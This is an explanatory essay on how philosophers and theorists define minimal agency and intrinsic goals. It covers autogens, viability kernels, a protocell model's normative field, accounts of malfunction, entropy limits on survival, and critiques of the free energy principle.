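
### The autogen

A flame uses up the wax it depends on, and a hurricane cools the warm sea that drives it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think all self-organising processes undermine their own conditions in this way. Such processes arise where there is a difference in energy, and the better organised they become, the faster they even it out. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call them "terminal" processes, meaning that they run until they can go no further, as sugar dissolves in tea until the concentration is the same everywhere. A "target-directed" process instead comes to rest at a state set by conditions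 inside the system. Life therefore has to use self-organisation while preventing it from reaching its end state.

Their model of how this could happen is the *autogen*, a hypothetical particle built like a simple virus but able to repair and reproduce itself without a host cell. It combines two processes, each of which would stop without the other.

One process is catalysis. Molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B, and B speeds up the formation of A, so both multiply. If nothing intervenes, they use up the raw materials and drift apart, and the reaction gradually stops. In the other process, molecules that fit together like tiles assemble into a shell. The growing shell removes these molecules from the surrounding liquid, so growth may stop before the shell closes.

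Suppose that the catalysis produces shell molecules as a by-product. Shells will grow best where catalysis is fastest, because it keeps replenishing the shell molecules there, so a shell is likely to close around some of the catalysts. The closed shell keeps A and B together and separates them from their raw materials, which stops the catalysis before the materials run out. If something later breaks the shell in a place with enough raw materials, the catalysis starts again and produces more shell molecules until another shell closes. If the contents have scattered, two autogens may form.

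Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that two self-organising processes linked in this way are necessary and sufficient for the simplest kind of teleology. The target state is the closed particle, which preserves the ability to rebuild itself from new material. They say that this thermodynamic organisation, not closure of constraints, defines an autogen.

But a closed autogen has no metabolism. It needs no energy to stay as it is, so between breakages it persists much as a stone does. It therefore fits poorly with Jonas's idea that an organism exists only by continually doing something, and with Heylighen's condition that a goal must be far from equilibrium. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this sort of organisation only a candidate for minimal autonomy, because someone would still have to show that it regenerates its own constraints. The argument also depends on how a hypothetical chemistry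 would behave.

### Three conditions for agency

A system can have a standard of success that something else meets for it. When a cat pulls a cold kitten closer, the cat's action meets the kitten's need. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that a system must satisfy to count as an agent.

The first requirement is *individuality*, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody treats them as one. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some things must distinguish themselves, as a cell does by continually producing its own membrane.

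Their second condition is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system must be a source of its interaction with the environment and not merely undergo it. This is hard to define. It can't simply mean that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird gets most of that energy from the wind. Statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings may not identify actions either, because someone diving off a cliff moves, for most of the way down, much like someone who has fallen off it.

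Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, they write

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. Both depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver is standing on solid ground. In the third equation, the system's own state changes one of those conditions, p, for a limited time. The diver's muscles do this at the moment of the jump. Gravity determines the motion after that, but the dive is still something the diver did.

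*Normativity* is the remaining condition. The system must regulate its interaction according to a norm that comes from the system itself. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body, but it is not an attempt to achieve anything. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
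|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in or losing molecules by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated. To be an agent, the network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. The norms come from the ways the network could fall apart.

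Living things can meet this definition, but it doesn't mention metabolism, so Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether something that isn't alive could meet it too. They find it very difficult to imagine a system that satisfies all three conditions and is not an agent.

### Does an agent have to anticipate?

López-Díaz and Gershenson think a system could maintain itself and have goals without being an agent. They call a system *autonomous* if it produces and maintains the constraints it needs while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. It is *goal-directed* if its organisation steers it toward states in which it remains viable. It is an *agent* only if it also adjusts its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what might happen. They place open-endedness, the ability to create new ways of sensing and acting, beyond agency.

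To separate these conditions, they start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's diagram of how a cell makes and assembles its parts, and add sensing and response. They give each process its own time lag, then remove parts of the diagram to see what is left. Without sensing and response, the system still produces its own constraints, so it can be autonomous, but it cannot adjust how it deals with its environment. Removing more relations eventually leaves a pair of processes that sustain each other, which resembles the autogen. They warn against reading the sequence as the order in which life evolved.

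The time lags matter because constraints wear out. A cell must replace an enzyme before its absence becomes fatal, so what the cell does now affects which constraints it will have later. López-Díaz and Gershenson see a primitive form of anticipation in this. Such anticipation doesn't require a separate part that makes predictions. For example, a cell that pumps out salt only after too much has leaked in is restoring a previous state, while one that starts pumping when the water outside begins to get saltier is acting before the excess builds up.

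They group the 2009 definition with accounts that treat robust self-stabilisation as agency, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also be stable. The thermostat example is unfair. A thermostat's parts do not depend on one another to keep existing, so it would not satisfy the definition's individuality condition.

The flame is harder to rule out. Burning, vaporising wax and drawing in air depend on one another, and each would stop without the others. So the answer seems to depend on whether drawing in air changes the flame's interaction with its surroundings or is part of that interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this distinction is incomplete.

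It is also unclear how much anticipation adds to adaptivity. Di Paolo's adaptive bacterium already responds to where its energy level is heading, before the level reaches the limit. If that counts as anticipation, the two proposals are similar. But López-Díaz and Gershenson seem to require something more, that an agent can revise the connection between what it senses and what it does. They suggest experimental signs of this, but describe the thresholds as still conceptual.

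A bacterium that swims toward sugar probably passes all of these tests, so the dispute is mostly about simpler systems. Some of it disappears once we distinguish having a goal, having parts with functions, and being an agent. A cell with no senses, for example, might have a goal without being an agent. But there is still disagreement about the simplest thing that can have a goal. Under the 2009 version of closure, a candle flame has a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson would deny this, because they base goals on autonomy and the flame isn't autonomous. For Deacon and García-Valdecasas, the flame is a terminal process, and the simplest thing with a goal is a particle that is inert most of the time.

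## Can the boundary between success and failure be computed?

It is hard to define in words what a flame or an autogen needs in order to exist. But if a standard of success comes from a system's conditions of existence, we should be able to calculate the boundary between success and failure for a simple enough system. Researchers have been working on this since the 1950s. At first they chose the boundary themselves, but some have since tried to derive it from the system's own chemistry.

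### Essential variables

The idea of such a boundary goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), he noted that an animal's variables differ greatly in how much they matter to its survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called variables that are closely related to survival and to one another *essential variables*. If a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing soon stops too and its body cools to room temperature.

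On this definition, an animal survives as long as every essential variable stays within its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. Glucose should make up between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent of the blood. When it falls too low, the liver releases more and the animal gets hungry. The definition also covers learned behaviour. A kitten may walk into a fire, but an experienced cat moves closer as the fire dies down and further away as it flares up, which keeps its skin at a moderate temperature.

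Ashby proposed finding a species' essential variables by disturbing its members and watching what happens. Large changes in some variables fade away, while large changes in others grow until the animal turns into "something very different from what it was originally". He accepted that this test would only rank the variables roughly. He considered it objective, but somebody still has to decide what counts as very different.

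Ashby's limits also describe only an animal's current state. Someone who has just fallen out of an aeroplane still has normal blood glucose. To tell that this person is in trouble, we need to know which states they can still reach.

### The viability kernel

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory that supplies the missing part. Let K be the viability set, the states in which a system still exists. The *viability kernel* is the part of K from which the system can stay in K indefinitely:

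Viab(K) = { s in K : some course of action from s keeps the system in K at all later times }

Suppose an agent lives on a long line with food at one end. Its state is its distance x from the food and its energy e. It can move one unit a minute in either direction or stay where it is, and it burns one unit of energy a minute whatever it does, so each unit of distance takes at least one unit of energy. If it reaches the food with any energy left, it refills to 10 units and can stay there and keep refilling. The agent is alive while e is greater than zero, so K contains every state with positive energy.

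Travelling straight to the food takes x minutes and x units of energy. If e is greater than x, the agent arrives with e − x units left and can then live by the food indefinitely. If e is less than x, its energy runs out on the way, and if the two are equal, it runs out just as the agent arrives. No other route is quicker, so the kernel is

Viab(K) = { (x, e) : e > x }

An agent 4 units from the food with 6 units of energy is in the kernel. With 3 units of energy it would still be alive, but it would be outside the kernel because it would die whatever it did.

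The difference e − x is a safety margin. Moving toward the food doesn't change the margin, because distance and energy fall together. Each minute of waiting reduces it by 1, and each minute of moving away reduces it by 2. If the agent with 6 units of energy walks the wrong way for one minute, it will be 5 units from the food with 5 units of energy. This mistake is fatal, although the agent will live for another five minutes. The viability set alone would not reveal the mistake, because the agent is still inside it.

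An agent in the kernel can survive, but it can also fail. Even an agent standing next to the food could wander off and starve. The kernel also depends on what the agent can do. If the agent could travel twice as fast for the same energy per minute, it would only need e to be greater than x/2.

The kernel is harder to find for more realistic systems, and *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that computing it is not easy in general. Under the strict definition, the kernel of a real organism is probably empty, since no organism lives forever. *The method of characteristics revisited* shows how to handle some cases where the kernel is empty by looking for the states with the longest "life expectation" inside the viability set.

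The mathematics works the same way wherever the constraints come from. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies it to a lake and the farms beside it. From some starting points, even the strictest controls can't stop the lake from becoming overloaded with nutrients or the farming from becoming unsustainable. People chose those constraints because they want clean water and working farms. A viability kernel therefore doesn't show that a goal is intrinsic, which would require the boundary of the viability set to come from the system itself.

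### A boundary that comes from chemistry

Barandiaran and Egbert argue that existing models are incomplete. In some, the modeller imposes a boundary and studies the behaviour that keeps a system within it. In others, the boundary comes from the system's metabolism, but the system has no behaviour to judge. They built a model that has both behaviour and a boundary that comes from metabolism, starting with a very simple protocell.

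The protocell has two ingredients. A stands for all the chemicals of its metabolism lumped together, and F stands for all its food. Two reactions take place:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

In the first, two units of A turn a unit of food into a third unit of A, and the reaction can also run backwards. In the other, A breaks down. If A and F also stand for the concentrations, then

dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A

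where k_b, k_f and k_d set the speeds of the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the breakdown. Barandiaran and Egbert use k_b = 0.45 and set the other two to 1, which gives

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

Suppose the food stays at F = 1.4. If A = 1, the forward reaction makes 0.7 units of A per unit of time, but the cell loses 1.075, so A falls. If A = 4, the cell makes 11.2 and loses 8.8, so A rises. If A = 10, it makes 70 and loses 85, so A falls again. The cell therefore has two stable states, at A = 0 and at about A = 7.57, with a tipping point between them at about 1.76. The cell recovers if A is above the tipping point and decays if A is below it.

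The tipping point exists because making A requires two units of A to start with. When A is scarce, production falls faster than breakdown does. With too little food, production can never keep up, however much A there is. The living state disappears when F drops below

F = (2/k_f) √(2k_b k_d/3) ≈ 1.095

Nobody has to decide that 1.76 is the danger level or that 1.095 is too little food. Both numbers follow from the reactions. Barandiaran and Egbert use them to divide the possible combinations of A and F into regions:

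- In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if the food stays at its present level.
- In the *precarious* region, the cell is alive but will die unless the food increases.
- In the *terminal* region, the cell is still alive but will die however the food changes, because the food inside it can't increase fast enough. For example, its membrane may let in only so much at a time.
- The cell is *dead* when A = 0.

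Their viable region is smaller than the viability kernel, which also includes precarious states from which the cell could still be saved. The doomed agent in the energy example is in something like the terminal region.

### The normative field

Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity had already made the standard of success a matter of degree, but Barandiaran and Egbert thought it left too much undefined to be measured. Their alternative is the *normative field*, which gives, for each point in the precarious region, the smallest steady rate of increase in the environmental variable F that will bring the cell back to its viable region before it is too late.

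Solving the equation numerically shows how quickly food must return for a cell to survive. When F = 1, there is too little food to live on. A cell with A = 4 recovers if F rises from there by 0.05 per unit of time, but not if it rises by 0.02. If A = 2, a rise of 0.2 is too slow, but 0.3 is enough. The cell with more stored can wait longer for conditions to improve.

Behaviour is *norm-following* if its effect correlates positively with this field. In the precarious region, behaviour follows the norm if it increases the cell's food and goes against the norm if it reduces it. We can therefore judge a cell's behaviour before we know whether the cell will survive, and a cell can follow the norm and still die.

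### What chemotaxis adds

To give the cell some behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert added chemotaxis, movement guided by a chemical. In one version, the cell swims like the bacterium *E. coli*. It moves in a straight line while the food seems to be increasing and otherwise "tumbles" to face a random direction. Its sensing includes random errors, so it sometimes keeps going when it should turn.

Barandiaran and Egbert show three typical runs that start at different distances from the richest food. Two of the cells survive and one dies. One survivor starts in the precarious region, makes progress, then heads away from the food for a while before reaching the viable region, which it later leaves and has to re-enter. They count both detours as mistakes, even though the cell survives. The cell that dies also goes slightly the wrong way at first. By the time A has fallen to about 2, the cell is moving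 in the right direction but not gaining food fast enough. The three runs illustrate the definitions but don't show how often such cells would survive.

The other version removes the randomness, so that the cell always moves straight toward the richest food. At a distance x from the peak, the food level and the cell's movement are

F = 2e^(−x²)

dx/dt = −0.1x

Many starting points that lead to death when the food level is fixed now lead to survival. Barandiaran and Egbert call these the *adaptive* region, and call the precarious states that still lead to death the *futile* region.

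The two cells from the previous example end up in different regions. Both start where F = 1, about 0.83 units from the peak, and swim at the same speed. For each, the food initially increases by about 0.14 per unit of time. The cell with A = 4 passes the threshold of 1.095 after about 0.7 units of time, while A is still about 3.7, and survives. The cell with A = 2 needed an increase of more than 0.2, so it dies, even though its behaviour is norm-following throughout.

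### The model's limits

More food is always good for this protocell, so it only has to detect food, and its swimming doesn't depend on how much A it has. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a cell follows its norms blindly, and they note that experiments have found many species of bacteria whose movement depends on their metabolism. A version of the protocell that could sense its own A would connect the metabolism that sets the norm to the behaviour that follows it. The lack of this connection seems a serious limitation if the aim is to model a system pursuing its own goal, because an engineer could have attached the same food detector to a cell that didn't need food.

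They also say that the protocell arguably isn't an agent. A single self-amplifying reaction may be too little to make it an individual, and its surroundings determine its movements too completely for it to be a source of the interaction. Its metabolism also can't change, whereas real animals can build up a tolerance to poisons that would once have killed them. With several environmental variables, there may be many ways to return to safety, and they don't offer a general method for finding the normative field then.

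The normative field describes what would happen to the cell under different conditions, and what would have to change for it to survive. The cell neither contains nor uses a copy of this field, and Barandiaran and Egbert deny that the norm itself causes anything.

### Three ways for a part to fail

An organism's parts can also fail, and organisational accounts have struggled to explain how. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio define malfunction as a poor response to regulation, which seems to leave out a stopped heart. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, adds that their definition leaves out faults in the highest-level regulators themselves. If the nervous system doesn't trigger a stress response when the organism is in danger, it isn't responding poorly to regulation, because there is no higher regulator for it to respond to.

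His alternative is to compare what a part does with the normative field. F no longer has to be food in the environment, but could be the oxygen supply to the cells or the heart rate. He distinguishes three kinds of dysfunction, which body temperature can illustrate. Suppose that someone is dangerously cold and needs to warm up by at least one degree an hour:

- A *subfunctional* trait works in the right direction but too slowly. The person shivers, but this warms the body by only half a degree an hour.
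- A *malfunctional* trait works against the norm or has no consistent relation to it. The person sweats and gets colder.
- A *nonfunctional* trait does nothing, or nothing that makes a difference. The person doesn't shiver at all.

A trait's inactivity is a dysfunction only when the organism needs the trait to act. Not shivering on a warm day is therefore not a dysfunction. A stopped heart is both nonfunctional and dysfunctional, because the body always needs blood to circulate. This criterion fills the gap without appealing to the heart's ancestry. By the same criterion, the swimming of the protocell with A = 2 is subfunctional.

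Identifying which part is at fault is harder. If the protocell isn't getting enough food, its membrane may be letting in too little, or it may be swimming too slowly. Barandiaran suggests varying each trait within its realistic range to see which change would restore the supply. If neither trait has room to improve, the investigator would look for an earlier cause.

A related problem arises when one part makes up for another. If one kidney fails, the other can work harder and keep the blood clean, so the norm appears to be satisfied. Barandiaran replies that the extra work gradually scars the healthy kidney, and this damage reveals that the other one is dysfunctional. But the reply depends on the damage. If a spare organ could take over for life without strain, it is unclear what would make the failed one dysfunctional.

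Barandiaran also revised the normative field to cover organisms that are never entirely safe. If the protocell bursts at a level of A below the one at which A would settle, no viable region exists, and the cell has to keep alternating between eating more and eating less. The revised field therefore gives the smallest steady change needed to avoid irreversible disintegration, without requiring a safe region to return to.

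### What the modeller still supplies

In the protocell model, the chemistry fixes the line between recovery and decay, so Barandiaran and Egbert could not put it wherever they liked once they had chosen the reactions. If A broke down twice as fast, the minimum food level would rise from 1.095 to about 1.55. They chose the reactions so that the cell would have both a living and a dead state, but this seems no worse than choosing which cell to study.

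The terminal region is different because the equation for A doesn't produce one. However little A is left, a large enough supply of food would save the cell. At A = 0.1, a food level just over 20 would be enough. The cell is beyond saving only if something limits how fast or how far the food can increase, and the modeller has to add that limit. Barandiaran also concedes that a real cell would probably die long before A reached zero.

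Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, define a cell as dead if it can no longer return to a living state. In their toy metabolism, the cell has to spend ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, to make more of it. It can settle into an active state or into one where the ATP has run out and it can't restart production. They let the cell adjust its enzyme activity in any physically possible way and computed from which states it could return to the active one. It could not return from the depleted state. A dormant spore would count as alive on this definition as long as it could start growing again. But someone must specify the "representative living states" to which a cell must be able to return, and Himeoka and colleagues say that their framework does not choose them.

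More detailed models have the same gap. According to *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025), modellers usually assume that the cell exists and then add a condition for its death, with little consistency between models. In one simulation of *E. coli* under attack by antibiotics, a bacterium dies when a hole in its membrane passes a critical size. Some models of cell death have no explicit condition for death and treat one attractor as life and another as death. McShaffrey and colleagues object that a cell could be heading for the living attractor and still cross a fatal limit on the way.

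Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) were the first to explicitly derive a viability boundary from a system's own organisation, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. Their system was the glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid in the Game of Life and is much simpler than a living cell. In this cellular automaton, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Beer and colleagues mapped how the changes in each part of a glider make further changes possible, and used this network to work out which surroundings a glider can survive.

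The calculation covers the glider and the nearby cells that could affect it, 78 cells in all. About 144 quadrillion arrangements of these cells have a glider at the centre, and the glider lasts to the next step in only about 1 in 800 of them. Gliders aren't necessarily short-lived in practice, since most of these arrangements have many other live cells around the glider, and a glider on an empty grid goes on indefinitely. The calculation also casts doubt on Ashby's fixed list of essential variables, because the cells that matter to a glider's survival change from one step to the next and include some outside the glider.

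Even here, Beer and colleagues say the boundary depends partly on the observer. They treat a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even if a glider forms again immediately. If they had counted that as the same glider surviving, the boundary would have been different.

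## Does staying in a few low-entropy states amount to a goal?

We often know that an organism has a viability set without knowing which states belong to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider identifying the set incredibly hard even for a single *E. coli* bacterium. Entropy lets us describe the set without identifying its states. Only a tiny share of the ways of arranging a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a bacterium that stays alive must keep to a few states, whichever ones they are. Some theorists treat keeping to a few states as a goal in itself.

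### Schrödinger's observation

In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how organisms avoid decay. If we seal off a lifeless object, friction soon stops any movement inside it, its temperature evens out, and its chemicals react until nothing more happens. This end state is thermodynamic equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. An organism keeps going much longer than we would expect a lifeless object to.

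Schrödinger asked what an organism gains by eating, drinking and breathing. He answered that everything an organism does produces entropy, so it has to get rid of entropy as fast as it makes it. It takes in highly ordered food and returns it in a degraded form, which he described as feeding on "negative entropy". He thought the gain couldn't be matter as such, because one nitrogen atom is as good as another, or energy, because an adult's energy content stays about the same.

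After other physicists objected, Schrödinger made a partial concession in an added note. One of them, Francis Simon, had pointed out that low entropy alone doesn't explain why we eat organic compounds and not charcoal, since charcoal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered. Schrödinger agreed, and accepted that the energy in food matters after all, partly because organisms dispose of entropy by giving off heat.

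The entropy in Schrödinger's argument is a physical quantity, k log D, where k is a constant and D measures the disorder of a body's atoms. We can think of D as the number of ways the atoms might be arranged. If all D arrangements are equally likely, Shannon's entropy is log₂ D bits, so the two quantities differ only in their units. This lets us use Shannon's mathematics to work out how entropy limits survival.

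### How entropy limits survival

Suppose that a system has N possible states, that n of them are viable, and that p is the probability of finding it in a viable one. We could identify its exact state in two steps, by first asking whether it is viable and then asking which viable or non-viable state it is in. The first answer carries at most 1 bit. If the system is viable, the second carries at most log₂ n bits. If it isn't, the second carries at most log₂ (N − n) bits, which is slightly less than log₂ N. The entropy H therefore can't exceed the average total:

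H ≤ 1 + p log₂ n + (1 − p) log₂ N

Rearranging this gives a limit on the probability of being viable:

p ≤ (log₂ N + 1 − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n)

Take a system with 2²⁰ states, about a million, of which 2¹⁰, or 1,024, are viable. If its entropy is 18 bits, then

p ≤ (20 + 1 − 18) / (20 − 10) = 0.3

The maximum possible entropy here is 20 bits, so at 18 bits the probability is spread over a large part of the state space. At most 30 per cent of it can then fall within the viable states, wherever they are. At 20 bits, at most 10 per cent can.

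Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who derive this result, also give a rounded version without the extra 1 bit. In this example it gives a limit of 0.2, which is too low, because the exact maximum is about 0.29. For a real organism the rounding makes no practical difference. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of a bacterium's atoms would make a living *E. coli*. If the entropy were 460,000 bits below its maximum, which is 1 per cent of 46 million, the chance of finding the bacterium alive would be at most about 1 per cent.

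Although high entropy makes survival unlikely, low entropy doesn't guarantee that survival is likely. In the example with a million states, a system that is certain to be in one particular dead state has zero entropy and zero probability of being viable. Similarly, a dead mammoth frozen in permafrost can stay in much the same condition for thousands of years. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that a low-entropy system need not keep its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

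Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival, and it could at most be part of an organism's goal. Even so, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as their main viability function, partly because they can calculate it without listing the viable states.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a much more ambitious theory on a similar idea. Many biological theories are about what things must do to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues reverse the question and ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They answer that anything that lasts must behave as if it were trying to avoid states that are unusual for it.

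They measure how unusual a state x is by its *surprise*, or surprisal:

surprise(x) = −ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of finding the system in that state over the long run. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, warns that the term "surprise" has caused much confusion, because in this sense it is not a feeling. A bacterium or a stone can be in a surprising state, meaning an improbable one.

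Body temperature shows how this works. Suppose that a person's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The surprise of a temperature T is then

surprise(T) = (T − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²) + constant = 2(T − 37)² + constant

A temperature of 38 degrees is 2 nats more surprising than 37 degrees. A temperature of 39 is 8 nats more surprising than 37, so temperatures around 39 are about 3,000 times less likely than temperatures around 37.

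The long-run average of surprise is entropy, so a system that keeps its average surprise low also keeps its entropy low, as Schrödinger said organisms do. If the standard deviation doubled from 0.5 to 1 degree, the average surprise would rise by 1 bit (about 0.69 nats).

Why would a system behave in this way? Random disturbances are always pushing the person's temperature around, and if nothing opposed them, it would drift further and further from 37. If the distribution is nevertheless steady, something must be bringing the temperature back. For the bell curve in this example, and disturbances of strength Γ, the simplest rule that keeps the distribution steady is

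dT/dt = −4Γ(T − 37) + random disturbances

The term 4(T − 37) is the slope of the surprise, so the temperature tends to move toward less surprising values, and faster where the slope is steeper. Apart from the disturbances, the equation is the same as the one for the ball in a bowl of oil. Systems with more variables can also circulate through equally surprising states, as in a regular rhythm. Friston and colleagues use this circulation to distinguish steady states that are out of equilibrium from those in equilibrium.

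The theory also needs a boundary between a system and its surroundings. It uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates the inside from the outside. If we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In their example of a cell, the sensory states are the surface of the membrane and the active states are the protein filaments beneath it.

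Because the two sides interact through the blanket, the state of the inside usually carries information about the outside. Friston and colleagues pair the most likely internal state, given the blanket, with a probability distribution over what is outside. They call this distribution a belief, though it doesn't have to be conscious. *Free energy* is then

free energy = surprise + mismatch

where the mismatch is a measure of how far the belief differs from the distribution that the blanket actually implies. The mismatch is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. As *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out, this is not the free energy of physics, despite the name.

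An animal can reduce free energy in two ways. If its skin is warmer than usual, it can correct its belief by registering that it is hot, which reduces the mismatch, or it can move into the shade, which reduces the surprise. Friston and others call the combination *active inference*. The theory treats preferences as expectations, so an animal "prefers" 37 degrees in the sense that its model assigns a high probability to being at that temperature. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), minimising the surprise of a state corresponds to maximising its value.

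If this is right, a system's goals can be read from its long-run behaviour, and nobody has to assign them. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) refers to the "goal states encoded by the steady-state density", meaning the states the system is most likely to be in over the long run. The paper also says, informally, that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

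### Typical states and good states

The step from typical states to preferred ones is the weakest part of this argument. Suppose an illness changes how someone's body regulates heat, so that their temperature now varies around 39 degrees with the same spread as before. After a while, 39 is typical for that person and 37 is 8 nats more surprising than 39. If typical states are preferred states, the person has acquired a new goal and is achieving it. The attractor account had the same problem with the faulty thermostat.

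One solution is to hold the expectations fixed. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that active inference models usually do this while an agent chooses what to do. A body that expects 37 degrees and is stuck at 39 is then failing. But in many simulations the researcher supplies the expectations as a separate "preference distribution", which Kiefer acknowledges works much like an ad hoc reward in practice. The simulated agent's goal is then assigned. We could instead base the expectations on what is normal for the species, but then the standard depends on the organism's ancestry or its relatives, and not only on its own dynamics.

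The principle also covers too much. A stone has typical states, and it strays from them less than any animal does. In 2020, Friston and colleagues stated the principle for any "thing" that reaches a steady state out of equilibrium. They said that their description of perception and action applies to anything that exists, because anything that exists has a Markov blanket.

They could exclude the stone because it is close to equilibrium and has little of the circulating motion that the theory requires. Their 2022 account also restricts the straightforward use of the principle to things whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states, which it describes as "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics". But this kind of restriction still allows things that aren't organisms. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that pendulums, power grids and candles may also have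 steady-state descriptions.

The principle doesn't imply low entropy either. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues say that their basic mathematics applies equally to high-entropy steady states, and that they later narrow it to low entropy to describe biological systems. So a system that ends up spread over nearly all its possible states is also moving toward its least surprising ones. The low entropy that Schrödinger thought was special to life is therefore an extra assumption here.

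Friston and colleagues might not be troubled by this, because they describe the principle as almost tautological. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics. Nobody can learn to throw a ball from that principle, but a physicist can use it to calculate the path of a particular throw. Similarly, they say, a researcher can write down a specific model of an animal's expectations and test that model. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a tool for building models. The principle is less helpful as an account of goals, because if a description fits a system whatever the system does, we can't use it to tell when the system is failing.

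### Where is the blanket?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea of a Markov blanket in the 1980s to analyse networks of variables. Suppose that in a model with three variables, clouds affect rainfall and rainfall affects the size of a puddle. Once we know how much rain has fallen, knowing about the clouds doesn't help us predict the puddle's size. The rainfall is therefore the puddle's Markov blanket, but it isn't a physical boundary around the puddle. If we add sunshine to the model, because it dries puddles out, the blanket then includes sunshine as well, although the puddle itself hasn't changed.

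Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made an objection of this kind in 2022. They argued that work on the free energy principle tends to treat a blanket in a researcher's model as if it were a physical boundary in the world. If the blanket belongs to the model, it can't show that an organism distinguishes itself from its surroundings, which is what Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde required of an agent.

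Friston's side has partly accepted this. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) warn against taking the features of such models as literal representations, and say that the models' idealisations prevent us from drawing direct conclusions about the nature and scope of agency. They also say that a blanket need not follow the boundary of any familiar biological unit, and that we can draw nested blankets around cells, people and whole societies.

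This flexibility helps modellers study several scales at once, but it makes it harder to say whose goal is being pursued. If a liver cell, a liver and a patient each have a blanket, each also has typical states, so the theory needs some other basis for treating the patient's survival as the liver's purpose.

### Gaps in the derivation

Critics have also found mistakes in the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines the version that Friston published in 2013. That version defined a blanket by requiring that the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. More recent papers instead require the inside and the outside to be statistically independent once we know the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither condition implies the other.

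Their counterexample has four variables, one each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The inside and the outside never affect each other directly, but they are still correlated when we know the present state of the senses and actions, which make up the blanket. This is because the blanket's present state doesn't record its past. Suppose a channel in a cell's membrane opened a minute ago and let salt out. The cell is now less salty and the surrounding water is saltier. Knowing that the channel is closed now doesn't remove the correlation.

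Biehl and colleagues also found counterexamples to the 2013 paper's central result, that the system's internal and active states always change as if they were reducing a free energy. They showed that even where a suitable belief exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one, so the internal states of such a system need not appear to reflect an accurate inference about what is happening outside.

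In their reply, Friston and colleagues said that some of these observations were correct but that none was fatal. They argued that the principle was only ever meant for systems that satisfy both conditions, but admitted that the early papers hadn't made this explicit. Biehl and colleagues accept that newer versions escape their counterexamples, because the belief now depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket, not on the actual internal state. But they point out that the blanket alone determines the most likely state. It is therefore unclear why we should say that the inside of the system holds the belief.

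Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied the simplest systems that could satisfy both conditions, in which weakly connected variables affect one another in proportion to their size. They found that the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of settings, which require a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. They think more complicated systems are unlikely to meet the conditions more easily, because stronger and less regular interactions make the inside and the outside harder to separate.

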